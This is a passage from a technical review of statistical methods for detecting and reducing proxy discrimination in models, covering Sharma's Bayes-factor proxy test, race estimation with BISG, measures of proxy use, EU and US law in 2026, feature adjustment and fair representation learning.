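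The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of any false flag below 5%, but with 600 tests each p-value has to be below about 0.00008. Holm's version, which Tramèr and colleagues use, gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. It applies the Bonferroni level to the smallest p-value and relaxes the level for each larger one.

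The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of flags that are false. With m tests, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and treats that result and all smaller ones as significant. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030, with the other five above 0.05. Two results are significant under Bonferroni and Holm, but four are under Benjamini–Hochberg, because the fourth p-value, 0.018, is below 4 × 0.005 = 0.020.

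*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) adopts the same aim for flagging subgroups, under the name "false flagging rate". This aim suits a proxy audit because reviewers can tolerate a few unnecessary reviews if most flags are sound. Tang and colleagues prove that their version works when the groups do not overlap. Tests of many features on the same people are not independent, so the 5% is only approximate for them.

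Holding back some of the data is another safeguard. Tramèr and colleagues searched one part of the Staples data for subgroups with large price differences and tested the candidates on the rest. Of 224 candidates, 100 were still significant after correction. The final report listed 21, because it left out any subgroup whose difference was no larger than that of a broader group containing it. An auditor who thinks of a new test after seeing these results needs fresh data for it, because the results influenced the choice of test. The auditor therefore sets the number of rounds in advance, and the software reserves a separate test set for each. More rounds make each test set smaller, and planning for three rounds instead of one reduced the number of candidates from 224 to 125.

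Some groups are too small for any test to show whether a difference is real. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme a group's figures must be to be significant, given the group's size. The same calculation can be done for a feature value that 20% of the population have. In a group of 100, at least 28 people must have the value for a one-sided test at the 5% level to be significant. The minimum is five people in a group of ten, and four in a group of five. Correcting for multiple tests raises these minimums.

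*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating such a group as unresolved rather than cleared. The auditor should report the group's size, the raw difference, its confidence interval and the smallest difference the test could have detected. Collecting more data or merging the group with similar ones may settle the question. If not, the auditor needs other evidence, such as how the decision procedure works and which features it uses. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) similarly criticises subgroup searches that return yes-or-no verdicts on noisy estimates, and names confidence intervals as a direct remedy.

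### The distributional proxy test

Sharma proposes a rule that applies the same standard to every feature and group. Sharma works for Upstart, a US consumer lending company that funded the research. Upstart has a commercial interest in the methods and patents pending on some of them.

The test takes one protected group at a time.

1. Calculate the group's base rate, π.
2. Cut the feature into regions. Each value of a categorical feature is a region, and a numeric feature can use quantile bins.
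3. Calculate the group's share of the people in each region.
4. Take the highest share, or the highest lower confidence bound.
5. Flag the feature if this figure is at least the threshold T.

The threshold comes from Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds. For a region R,

P(S=1 | R) / P(S=0 | R) = [P(R | S=1) / P(R | S=0)] · π / (1 − π)

The expression in square brackets is the Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier a value in the region is inside the group than outside it. The auditor chooses the smallest Bayes factor, B, that should count as a proxy. Substituting B for the bracket and solving for the share P(S=1 | R) gives

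T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Flagging any region in which the group's share exceeds a fixed cut-off, such as 95%, would require much stronger evidence for small groups than for large ones. A share of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If half the sample belongs to the group, the odds before seeing the feature are even, so the Bayes factor must be at least 19. If the base rate is 3%, the starting odds are 3 to 97, so the Bayes factor must be at least 19 × 97/3, or about 614. This rule would therefore almost always miss proxies for small minorities.

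| Base rate | Bayes factor needed to reach 95% | T for B = 3 | T for B = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 8.5% | 37.0% |
| 20% | 76 | 42.9% | 82.6% |
| 50% | 19 | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 92.3% | 98.7% |

Because T is well above the base rate, the test is also less likely to flag a feature by chance. With a base rate of 20% and B = 3, a region needs a share of 43% to be flagged. If an unrelated feature were cut into 100 bins of 100 people, the highest share in any bin would typically be only 30%. Bins of ten people would still produce false flags.

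The formula leaves the choice of B open. Sharma uses 19 as an illustration and elsewhere uses 3, a conventional minimum in statistics for evidence worth reporting. An organisation can set two thresholds to sort features into low, medium and high risk. Sharma also suggests taking reference points from features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, which differ between demographic groups. This keeps the standard consistent with past decisions, but builds any mistakes in those decisions into the threshold. A lender that wants to keep its features has a reason to choose a high B, so an outside reader should ask for the Bayes factors as well as the list of flagged features.

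### Applying the test to the Adult data

Women are about 33% of the Adult sample, so the threshold T is 90.4% for a Bayes factor of B = 19 and 59.8% for B = 3. Among people whose "relationship" value is "wife", 99.9% are women, which exceeds both thresholds. Even the lower confidence bound on that share implies a Bayes factor of 667.

"Unmarried" passes the threshold at B = 3 but not at B = 19. Women are 77% of the people with this value, which is odds of 3.28 to 1. The starting odds are about 0.50 to 1, so the Bayes factor is about 6.6. Every value other than "wife" and "unmarried" has a Bayes factor below 2. The feature is flagged at either threshold because of "wife", but the choice of B determines whether a reviewer also looks at "unmarried", which applies to more women than "wife" does.

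The test flags a feature only when members of the group being tested are overrepresented among the people who have it. "Husband" almost rules out being a woman, but its Bayes factor for women is close to zero, so the test flags it only when the auditor runs it for men. The auditor therefore has to run the test for every group.

Sharma's results for the other features show that, by concentrating on a single region, the test can flag a rare category and miss a common one that predicts sex better. At B = 19, it flags occupation as a proxy for being female because 228 of the 242 people in private household service are women. It does not flag marital status as a proxy for sex. Men are 89% of people in the largest category, married with a civilian spouse, which gives a Bayes factor of only 3.8. Yet guessing sex from membership in that category gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.73. The figure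 for private household service is only 0.51, because so few people have the job. An auditor therefore needs the total variation distance and the number of people in each flagged region as well as the Bayes factor.

Requiring equal evidence for every group is defensible, but the results for race show that it doesn't mean equal certainty about who belongs to a group. The dataset's "Other" category contains 0.8% of the sample, so T is only 13.7% at B = 19. A Dominican birthplace passes because 21 of the 103 people born in the Dominican Republic are in this category. A model could learn something about race from that birthplace, but anyone who inferred "Other" from it would be wrong about four times in five. White people are 85.5% of the sample, so their T is 99.1%, and no value reaches it.

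### The synthetic detection study

Sharma compared the test with five common measures on artificial data in which the true link was known. Each dataset had 10,000 records and a group with a base rate of 20%. The test used ten regions and B = 19, for a threshold of 0.826. Three kinds of feature had a link to the group:

- In the smooth ramp, the group's share rises steadily with the feature and is highest in the top tenth of values.
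- The local pocket has a high share in the fifth tenth of values and a lower, constant share everywhere else.
- The rare value is a yes-or-no feature with a "yes" for 1% of people, among whom the share is high.

A setting called strength controls how high the share is. At strength 19, the true share in the revealing region is exactly 0.826 for the pocket and the rare value, and 0.826 on average for the ramp's top tenth. The scores below are averages at this strength. AUC is the probability that the feature ranks a random group member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Distance correlation can detect curved relationships as well as linear ones.

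| Measure | Smooth ramp | Local pocket | Rare value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy test statistic | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.204 | 0.098 | 0.009 |
| Cramér's V | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Correlation (absolute) | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Distance correlation | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Correlation and AUC almost completely miss the local pocket, because it lies near the middle of the range and leaves the group averages nearly equal. Mutual information and Cramér's V detect it, but both give the rare value a very low score. No single cut-off on mutual information would work for all three shapes, because the rare value scores 0.014 even at strength 100, the same as the smooth ramp at strength 2.

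Sharma concludes that the other measures fail to identify rare and local proxies. About 83 of the 2,000 group members have the rare value, so a measure of the average link should be low, and whether that is a failure depends partly on what the auditor wants to know. The design also favours the proposed test, because the pocket coincides with one of the ten regions. If the pocket were split equally between two regions, the Bayes factor would be below 4.

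At strength 19, the average statistic is below 0.826 for all three shapes, so a feature exactly as revealing as the auditor's standard would usually not be flagged. This is probably because the averages are of lower confidence bounds rather than raw shares. For 1,000 people with a share of 0.826, the lower bound is about 0.81, which matches the table's figure for the smooth ramp. Small mismatches between the pocket and the region boundaries probably lower the pocket's score a little further.

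Using the lower bound makes the test stricter than the chosen B suggests, particularly for small regions. To pass at B = 19 with a base rate of 20%, a region of 1,000 people needs an observed share of about 85% (a Bayes factor of 22), and a region of 100 people needs 89% (a Bayes factor of about 32). This reduces false flags but makes rare proxies harder to catch, and catching them was a main reason for designing the test.

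### When the protected attribute is an estimate

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows who belongs to each group. US lenders often do not, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally prevents them from collecting applicants' race. Black and colleagues found that many instead use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address. As McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024) explain in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, it combines census figures using Bayes' rule:

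P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | race) · P(place | race) · P(race)

This assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. The assumption is less likely to hold when racial categories are broad. For example, Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

The result is a probability, Ŝ, for each person. To run the proxy test, the auditor averages these probabilities within each region instead of counting members. Let μ₁ be the average estimate among true members of the group and μ₀ the average among everyone else. If the true share of members in a region is p, Sharma shows that the expected estimate is

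p · μ₁ + (1 − p) · μ₀

Errors lower high shares towards the base rate. In Sharma's example, the base rate is 50%, and the method assigns a probability of 0.9 to every member and 0.1 to everyone else. A region with a true share of 95% then has an estimated share of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The apparent Bayes factor is about 6 instead of 19, so the region no longer passes.

The proposed correction lowers the threshold in the same way, from T to T · μ₁ + (1 − T) · μ₀. Here it falls from 0.95 to 0.86. The adjustment can be much larger for a minority that is hard to identify. Suppose a group has a base rate of 10% and its members receive an average probability of 0.6. If the estimates average 0.1 over the whole sample, non-members must average about 0.044. For B = 19, the threshold then drops from 0.68 to 0.42.

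To find μ₁ and μ₀, the auditor needs a sample of people whose race is known. The correction also assumes that these averages are the same in every region of the feature. That assumption fails if the feature is one of the inputs to the estimate. BISG uses location, so its average for a postcode already reflects the census figures for that area and may not be pulled towards the overall base rate at all. Lowering the threshold would then flag too many postcodes. Another risk is that a lender's applicants differ from the other residents of their area.

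Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) offer a more general condition in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*. The condition, called multiaccuracy, requires the estimates to be correct on average within every set of people that matters for the analysis. For a proxy test, those sets are the regions. Multiaccuracy is easier to satisfy than high accuracy because the estimates do not have to identify individuals reliably. With a large enough labelled sample, an auditor can check it by comparing the average estimate with the true share in each region.

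Estimated race can also distort comparisons of P(X | S). The usual method weights each person by their estimated probability of belonging to each group. McCartan and colleagues tested this on North Carolina's voter file, which records self-reported race. The true gap between White and Black voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but weighting by BISG probabilities gave 24.1. The method understates the gap because race is linked to party even among people with the same surname and location, which the weights can't capture. Assigning each person to a single race based on their probabilities is no safer, since it can either overstate or understate the gap.

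Extra information reduces the problem. McCartan and colleagues' own model estimated the gap at 48.5 points. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other known characteristics are taken into account, so it can't be used to test features derived from names. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) instead uses additional records with known race to learn how race varies with the outcome. An auditor could do the same with a feature in place of the outcome, provided that the people in those records resemble those in the audit.

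## Working out what a flagged feature means and what to do with it

### Proxy capacity and proxy use

A flag shows that a feature reveals group membership (proxy capacity), but not that a model's output depends on the feature in a way that disadvantages a group (proxy use). The distribution check compares the feature only with the protected attribute S, so it gives the same result whether a model relies heavily on the feature or ignores it.

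Weerts and colleagues illustrate the difference with face images. A modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour from them, but not every system that processes faces uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage. A feature with high capacity may go unused because it doesn't help to predict Y, or because a training method that penalises complexity drops it in favour of a more informative input.

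The simplest way to test whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature and see whether the output changes. An auditor might take a rejected applicant's record, replace only "wife" with "husband", and run the model again. If the rejection becomes an approval, the feature probably worked against the applicant. For a numeric feature, the auditor can plot one person's score across the feature's whole range. The auditor only needs to be able to submit records to the model. For a linear regression, the coefficient already shows the feature's effect. Some changes produce impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years of credit history, and the model's output for them doesn't reliably show how it treats real applicants.

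### Measuring association and influence together

A changed output shows that the feature matters, but the model may not be using the part of it that reveals S. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, show why with a bank that decides whom to offer loans. In a simplified version of their example, applicants are spread equally over four postcodes, two entirely white and two entirely black. Half of each group has expressed strong interest in a loan. The total variation distance between the groups' postcodes is 1, whichever of these rules the bank adopts:

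| Who receives an offer | White applicants | Black applicants | Association | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the white postcodes | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Everyone in one white and one black postcode | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Strongly interested people in white postcodes, weakly interested people in black ones | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the last rule, the bank disguises discrimination by making offers to the black applicants who are least likely to accept. Comparing offer rates would not reveal this. Changing an applicant's postcode can alter the decision under all three rules, so this test cannot distinguish the harmless rule from the other two.

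Datta and colleagues instead look inside the model for an intermediate computation, such as the yes-or-no question of whether a postcode is one of the white ones. If P is the result of that computation, its association with S is

d(P, S) = 1 − [H(P | S) + H(S | P)] / H(P, S)

where H is entropy. The association is 0 if P and S are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The influence of P is the probability that the output changes when the auditor swaps one person's value of P for that of another person chosen at random. A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use if any intermediate computation has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ. The table gives both figures for the computation that each rule performs on the postcode.

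The association measure accounts for both how well a feature predicts S and how well S predicts the feature, so that it doesn't flag every use of a feature that predicts S. The raw postcode predicts race perfectly, but race only narrows four postcodes down to two, so their association is 0.5. The auditor would therefore have to set ε above 0.5 to avoid flagging the harmless rule.

This method requires access to the model's code. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on inputs and outputs can meet all four of their reasonable requirements, because a proxy's effect can cancel out before it reaches the output. Their search can still miss many different expressions that each have a weak influence but together have a strong one. A person must also judge whether each use of a proxy is acceptable, for example because of a business necessity.

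Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapt the definition to models of the form Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. A component of such a model is any sum

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

Its association with S is the squared correlation, and its influence is Var(P) / Var(Ŷ).

An invented example shows why the definition includes fractions of a feature's contribution. Suppose a credit score is 0.6 × history + 0.8 × income, where history and income are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. History has a correlation of 0.7 with age, and income has a correlation of 0.3. The history term alone has an association of 0.49 with age and an influence of 0.36. The complete score has an association of 0.44. The history term plus half of the income term has an association of 0.56 and an influence of 0.52, so it is a stronger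 proxy than either the history term or the complete score.

Yeom and colleagues find such components by searching for the most influential one whose association is at least ε. They tried this on the Strategic Subject List, which the Chicago Police Department used to score people's risk of involvement in a shooting. They did not have the model, so they fitted a linear regression to the scores of 290,085 people, which explained about 80% of the variance. Among components whose association with race was at least 0.02, the most influential had an influence of 0.23. When the threshold was 0.05, the highest influence was below 0.01.

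Gang membership was the input most closely associated with race. Yeom and colleagues also tested the effect of treating its use as permissible, because it is a plausible cause of involvement in violence. Every component outside this exemption had an association below 0.033, compared with at least 0.06 for the strongest component overall. These results are reassuring about the fitted regression, but it leaves a fifth of the variation in the real scores unexplained. The exemption also assumes that the police record gang membership fairly.

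### What makes a correlate a proxy

Researchers disagree about which features should count as proxies. The length of a person's credit history is a good test case because it helps predict repayment, and older people have had more time to build one.

On the statistical account, any feature that predicts S is a proxy, regardless of why it predicts S, so credit history qualifies as a proxy for age. The distribution check and the measures of Datta and Yeom rely on this account.

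Kilbertus and others proposed a causal account of proxies in 2017. As Weerts and colleagues explain it, a proxy must be a descendant of S in a causal diagram, meaning that S causes it directly or through other variables. Credit history qualifies here too, since getting older makes a long history possible. A feature that only shares a cause with S does not qualify. The analyst must still judge which descendants to label as proxies.

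Under this account, a model also uses a feature if changing it would alter the model's output through other features. In an example from Weerts and colleagues, a hiring model gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject but a lot to years of programming experience. Studying software engineering leads to more programming experience, so changing the degree subject would alter the output. Similarly, a lender's model might ignore the length of a credit history but use a credit score that depends on it.

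Under a narrower definition from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, which Weerts and colleagues also describe, proxy discrimination occurs only if the feature predicts Y because S is causally linked to Y. An insurer would meet this definition by using membership of a Huntington's disease support group to predict health costs, because membership stands in for the gene that causes the disease. For credit history, the answer depends on why people with long histories repay more often. The history matters in its own right if they repay because they have learned to manage debt, but it stands in for age if they repay because older people have steadier incomes.

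An auditor can get some evidence of whether credit history is only a substitute for age by comparing people of similar ages. Suppose 93% of borrowers over 40 and 78% of younger borrowers repay, whether their credit histories are long or short. The two groups are equally large, and 80% of the older borrowers have long histories, compared with 20% of the younger ones. Overall, 90% of people with long histories repay, compared with 81% of those with short ones. This nine-point gap disappears within each age group, so credit history helped predict repayment only as a substitute for age. If the gap had remained, credit history would have added information of its own, although something else, such as income, might still explain the gap.

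Sharma objects to a similar definition, attributed to the US Federal Reserve, because whether a feature counts as a proxy depends on Y. The same feature could be a proxy in a model of default but not in a model of fraud. This is a drawback when screening hundreds of features for many models. But an auditor deciding whether one model should keep a flagged feature needs to know where the feature's predictive power comes from.

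### The "inextricable link" in EU law

EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment on grounds of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage. An organisation can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination generally has no such defence, and a claimant does not have to prove intent.

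Weerts and colleagues argue that an algorithm can discriminate directly without access to S. A claimant would have to show that the model used a criterion with an "inextricable link" to a protected characteristic, and that using it significantly influenced a worse outcome. These conditions correspond to capacity and use. The EU's Court of Justice has recognised such a link between pregnancy and sex.

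British courts require an exact correspondence, in which everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men, so it was direct discrimination even though it affected only those aged 60 to 64. The Court of Justice has been less strict, holding that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could directly discriminate by religion even though some people might wear such signs for political reasons.

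Weerts and colleagues infer from these cases that the link must be deterministic rather than statistical, though they acknowledge that no court has said so explicitly. Judges often ask whether the person would have met the criterion but for the protected characteristic. An auditor can therefore treat a large distance between distributions as a sign of a possible link, but not as proof of one.

In the Adult census data, "husband" is almost certainly inextricably linked to sex, because a woman in the same position would have a different label. A Laotian birthplace is probably not inextricably linked to race, even though the data contain no exceptions. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that country of birth cannot by itself justify a presumption about ethnic origin. A rule requiring 15 years of credit history would probably also fail the British test, because it excludes older people who have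 never borrowed along with everyone in their twenties.

### US law in late 2026

US law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, which can include choosing a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for S. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice has discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification.

For lending, the second category has lost much of its federal backing. Effective 21 July 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to state that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that neutral criteria adopted as proxies still count as intentional disparate treatment. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*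 (2026), the official commentary limits this to proxies that a creditor designs or applies with intent. A proxy that a model learns without the creditor intending it therefore appears to fall outside the amended regulation.

The courts may still overturn it. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in May, but Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the changes in the meantime. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed on 29 October.

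Disparate-impact claims remain available under other laws. The Supreme Court recognised them for employment in 1971 and for housing in 2015, and the new regulation does not affect the Fair Housing Act or state laws. Federal agencies are also retreating from disparate impact under other laws. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its disparate-impact rules (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department did the same in July. But fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) advises that creditors may still test for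 proxies and monitor outcomes by group.

### Keeping, removing or coarsening the feature

An organisation can best justify keeping a flagged feature when the feature predicts Y within each protected group, has a plausible connection to Y, and has no substitute that works as well while revealing less about group membership. The organisation should record this evidence when it makes the decision, because US disparate-treatment cases depend on whether it intended to discriminate.

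Removing the feature stops the model from using it directly, but also loses whatever the feature contributed to accuracy. The retrained model may also give more weight to other features that carry similar information. Removal makes most sense when the feature adds little to accuracy or its predictive power comes from S.

Coarsening a feature is a compromise. Sharma suggests trimming the length of credit history so that it no longer reveals age but still provides some information. Suppose 20% of applicants are over 60, and they make up 70% of those with at least 30 years of history. That is well above 43%, the share that corresponds to the proxy test's Bayes factor threshold of 3. If the lender records every history longer than ten years as ten, the top category might contain half of all applicants, 35% of them over 60, and would pass the test. But the cap leaves short histories unchanged,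 and these may still reveal that an applicant is young. The model also can no longer distinguish 12 years of history from 30.

### Adjusting the feature

Sharma's feature adjuster automates this compromise. It adds a correction to each person's value of the flagged feature:

X′ = X + g(O)

O stands for the person's other, unflagged features, and g is a small neural network or a set of decision trees. Training makes g minimise

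M² + λ · (average of g(O)²)

where M is a smoothed version of the highest group share in any region of the adjusted feature. The second term penalises large corrections, so a smaller λ allows a bigger reduction in proxy capacity. Training requires S, but the finished adjuster does not.

Sharma tested it on 2018 census data from California, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The proxy test had flagged education level as a proxy for the category "some other race alone", which is 11.7% of the sample. Among people without a high-school diploma, the lower confidence bound on the category's share was 29%, just above the 28% threshold that corresponds to a Bayes factor of 3.

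The model's AUC for ranking high earners above lower earners was 0.896 with education and 0.887 without. The last column below shows how much each version of the feature adds compared with removing it.

| Version of education level | Highest group share | Bayes factor | AUC gain over removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.294 | 3.16 | 0.0102 |
| Neural network, λ = 0.2 | 0.240 | 2.40 | 0.0091 |
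| Neural network, λ = 0.05 | 0.161 | 1.45 | 0.0079 |
| Decision trees, λ = 0.05 | 0.154 | 1.38 | 0.0077 |
| Neural network, λ = 0.001 | 0.140 | 1.23 | 0.0052 |
| Random noise, moderate | 0.256 | 2.61 | 0.0011 |
| Random noise, strong | 0.195 | 1.83 | −0.0003 |
| Removed | 0.114 | 0.97 | 0 |

At λ = 0.05, both adjusters reduce the highest share to about 0.16 and keep roughly three-quarters of the gain. The gentler correction at λ = 0.2 already passes the test and keeps 89% of the gain. Random noise is far worse because it blurs the information about income as well as race. In Sharma's synthetic data, the adjusters kept between 68% and 90% of the gain from strongly predictive proxies. In California, however, even the original feature adds only about 0.01 to the AUC.

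The adjustment also removes less information than the table suggests. The correction g(O) depends only on features the model already receives, so a sufficiently flexible model could compute it, subtract it from X′ and recover the original education level exactly. The full set of inputs therefore contains as much information about S as before, which probably helps explain why the model keeps so much of its accuracy. Capping a feature or adding noise, by contrast, permanently destroys some of the information.

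Sharma acknowledges that the method does not address complex proxies and does not claim that an adjusted feature complies with anti-discrimination law. It is unsettled whether a lender may use S to train the adjuster. A lender that wants to be sure the model cannot use a feature's original values should remove or coarsen that feature.

### Disparate impact can remain

Disparate impact depends on outcomes, which can be very unequal even when a feature reveals little about which group a person belongs to. Suppose incomes in two equally large groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and with averages half a standard deviation apart. Even in the top tenth of incomes, the Bayes factor for the richer group is only about 2.4, so the proxy test with ten regions and B = 3 flags nothing. Yet a lender that approves everyone with an income above the midpoint between the two averages would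 accept 60% of the richer group and 40% of the poorer one.

The ratio of these approval rates is 0.67, below the 0.8 minimum in the four-fifths guideline, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted for employment in 1978. Lowering the capacity of another feature would not change these rates, and they would not become acceptable even if income passed every proxy check.

Equal rates don't rule out discrimination either. Yeom and colleagues describe a racially discriminatory policing model whose operator lowers the risk scores of some members of the disadvantaged group until the groups' average scores match. The model still treats the other members of that group as unfairly as before.

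If creditworthiness differs between groups, an accurate model will reproduce the difference through whatever features it has. In that case, Sharma expects combinations of features that jointly reveal S to be critical for prediction, and therefore recommends testing separately for disparate impact. This means comparing approval rates across groups after any change to a feature, and looking for a less discriminatory model that still meets the lender's business objective.

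## Repeating the check on a learned representation

Adjusting or removing one flagged feature at a time leaves complex proxies in place. Fair representation learning instead transforms all the inputs together into a new representation, Z. An auditor can test Z by repeating the single-feature check on each of its coordinates.

### How developers train a fair encoder

The model has two parts: the encoder, Z = h(X), and a prediction head, Ŷ = f(Z). Ordinary training adjusts both parts to minimise the task loss, which measures the errors in the predictions. To make the encoder fair, developers add a penalty:

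total loss = task loss + λ · D(Z, S)

D measures how much the distribution of Z differs between protected groups, and λ sets how much this matters relative to accuracy. For each batch of records, the training program calculates both terms and adjusts the weights of the encoder and the head slightly to lower their total. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary encoder. Training requires S, but the finished encoder needs only X.

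*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) measured D with a second neural network, the adversary, trained to predict S from Z. The penalty grows as the adversary's predictions improve. Training alternates between improving the adversary and changing the encoder to make the adversary's predictions worse. The two can be hard to balance, because the encoder learns little from an adversary that is far too strong or weak. Edwards and Storkey sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy rose above 90%, and pausing the encoder's training when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%.

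An encoder that gives everyone the same vector would minimize the penalty but be useless, so the loss must also reward useful information. Edwards and Storkey could also add a term for how accurately another network reconstructs X from Z. This keeps information that later users may need for other tasks.

They also prove a limit on how much later decisions can differ between the two groups. If no yes-or-no rule of a given type, applied to Z, produces rates of "yes" more than 5 percentage points apart, a lender using a rule of that type on Z can't approve the groups at rates more than 5 points apart. To establish this limit, the developers need the best possible adversary, but training only approximates it.

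### The before-and-after protocol

Any encoder changes the distributions, so comparing the inputs with the fair encoder's output doesn't show how much of the change the penalty caused. The auditor also needs to compare them with the output of an encoder trained without the penalty.

1. Set aside people whose records play no part in training.
2. Divide these people into groups or bins by S, and use the same ones throughout.
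3. Train two encoders with the same design on the same data, one with the penalty and one with λ = 0.
4. Standardise each numeric input and each coordinate by subtracting its average over the held-out people and dividing by its standard deviation.
5. For every input and every coordinate, measure the distance between each group and everyone else.
6. Shuffle the values of S among the held-out people, repeat step 5 and record the largest distance. Do this several hundred times to see how large a distance chance alone produces.

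Testing on held-out people is essential because an encoder can match the groups in its training data without matching them elsewhere. Kong and colleagues saw a related problem when they compared their fair encoder with methods that directly penalise unequal predictions. On two tabular datasets, they found that the direct methods did better than the encoder on the training data but worse on new data, and they attribute this to overfitting.

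Standardising matters for the Wasserstein distance, which depends on a coordinate's scale. A coordinate that is 0 for everyone in one group and 0.01 for everyone in the other has a Wasserstein distance of only 0.01, even though the coordinate separates the groups perfectly and the head can multiply it by 100. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance does not depend on scale. A coordinate with the same value for everyone has a standard deviation of zero and carries no information, so the auditor can leave it out.

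Shuffling breaks any link between S and Z but preserves the relationships among the coordinates, so it gives a fair benchmark for the largest of many related distances. The benchmark can be high. Suppose the auditor has 200 held-out records in five groups of 40 and compares each group with the other 160 records. For a single coordinate chosen in advance, a KS distance has to exceed about 0.24 to be significant at the 5% level. With 50 coordinates there are 250 distances, and the largest would typically be around 0.3 even if no coordinate were linked to S.

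Comparing the fair encoder with the ordinary one shows how much of the change is due to the penalty. In a hypothetical audit, the largest distance is 0.45 among the inputs and 0.20 among the fair encoder's coordinates. If the ordinary encoder's largest distance is 0.60, encoding concentrated the information about S, and the penalty more than reversed this. If it is 0.22, almost all of the improvement would have occurred without the penalty.

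Training starts from random weights, so a second run of the same program produces different coordinates, and coordinate 7 of one encoder can't be meaningfully compared with coordinate 7 of another. The auditor should compare the largest distances, or the whole spread of distances, ideally over several training runs. The auditor should also report each encoder's accuracy, because an encoder that discards all information about its inputs will show no difference between groups.

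### Maximum mean discrepancy and EIPM

The protocol examines coordinates one at a time, but the penalty in training usually covers all of them together. Many penalties are integral probability metrics (IPMs). To define one, a developer chooses a set V of test functions, each of which turns a representation into a single number. The metric is the largest difference that any of them produces between the averages under two distributions, P and Q:

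IPM(P, Q) = max over v in V of |average of v(Z) under P − average of v(Z) under Q|

The metric is the total variation distance if V contains every function with values between 0 and 1, and the Wasserstein distance if V contains every function with a slope of at most 1. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications*, explain that a larger set of functions can detect more complex differences but makes the metric harder to calculate and its estimates less stable.

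Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a set of smooth functions for which there is an exact formula, so the program doesn't have to search for the best one or train an adversary. The formula relies on a kernel, which measures how similar two people's representations are. Kong and colleagues use

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖z − z′‖ is the distance between the two vectors. The kernel is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

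MMD² = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q)

If two groups have the same distribution, people are on average as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own, and the MMD is zero. With this kernel, any difference between the distributions makes the MMD positive. Park and colleagues warn that MMD is sensitive to the choice of kernel, although Kong and colleagues got similar results for any σ between 0.8 and 1.5.

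When S is continuous, there are no two groups to compare. Kong and colleagues instead compare the representations of people at each value of S with those of the whole sample, then average the results. They call this the expectation of integral probability metrics (EIPM):

EIPM = average over S of IPM(P(Z | S), P(Z))

The smoothing method used for single features also estimates P(Z | S), giving more weight to people with similar values of S. The training method, FREM ("Fair Representation using EIPM with MMD"), uses the estimated EIPM as the penalty D.

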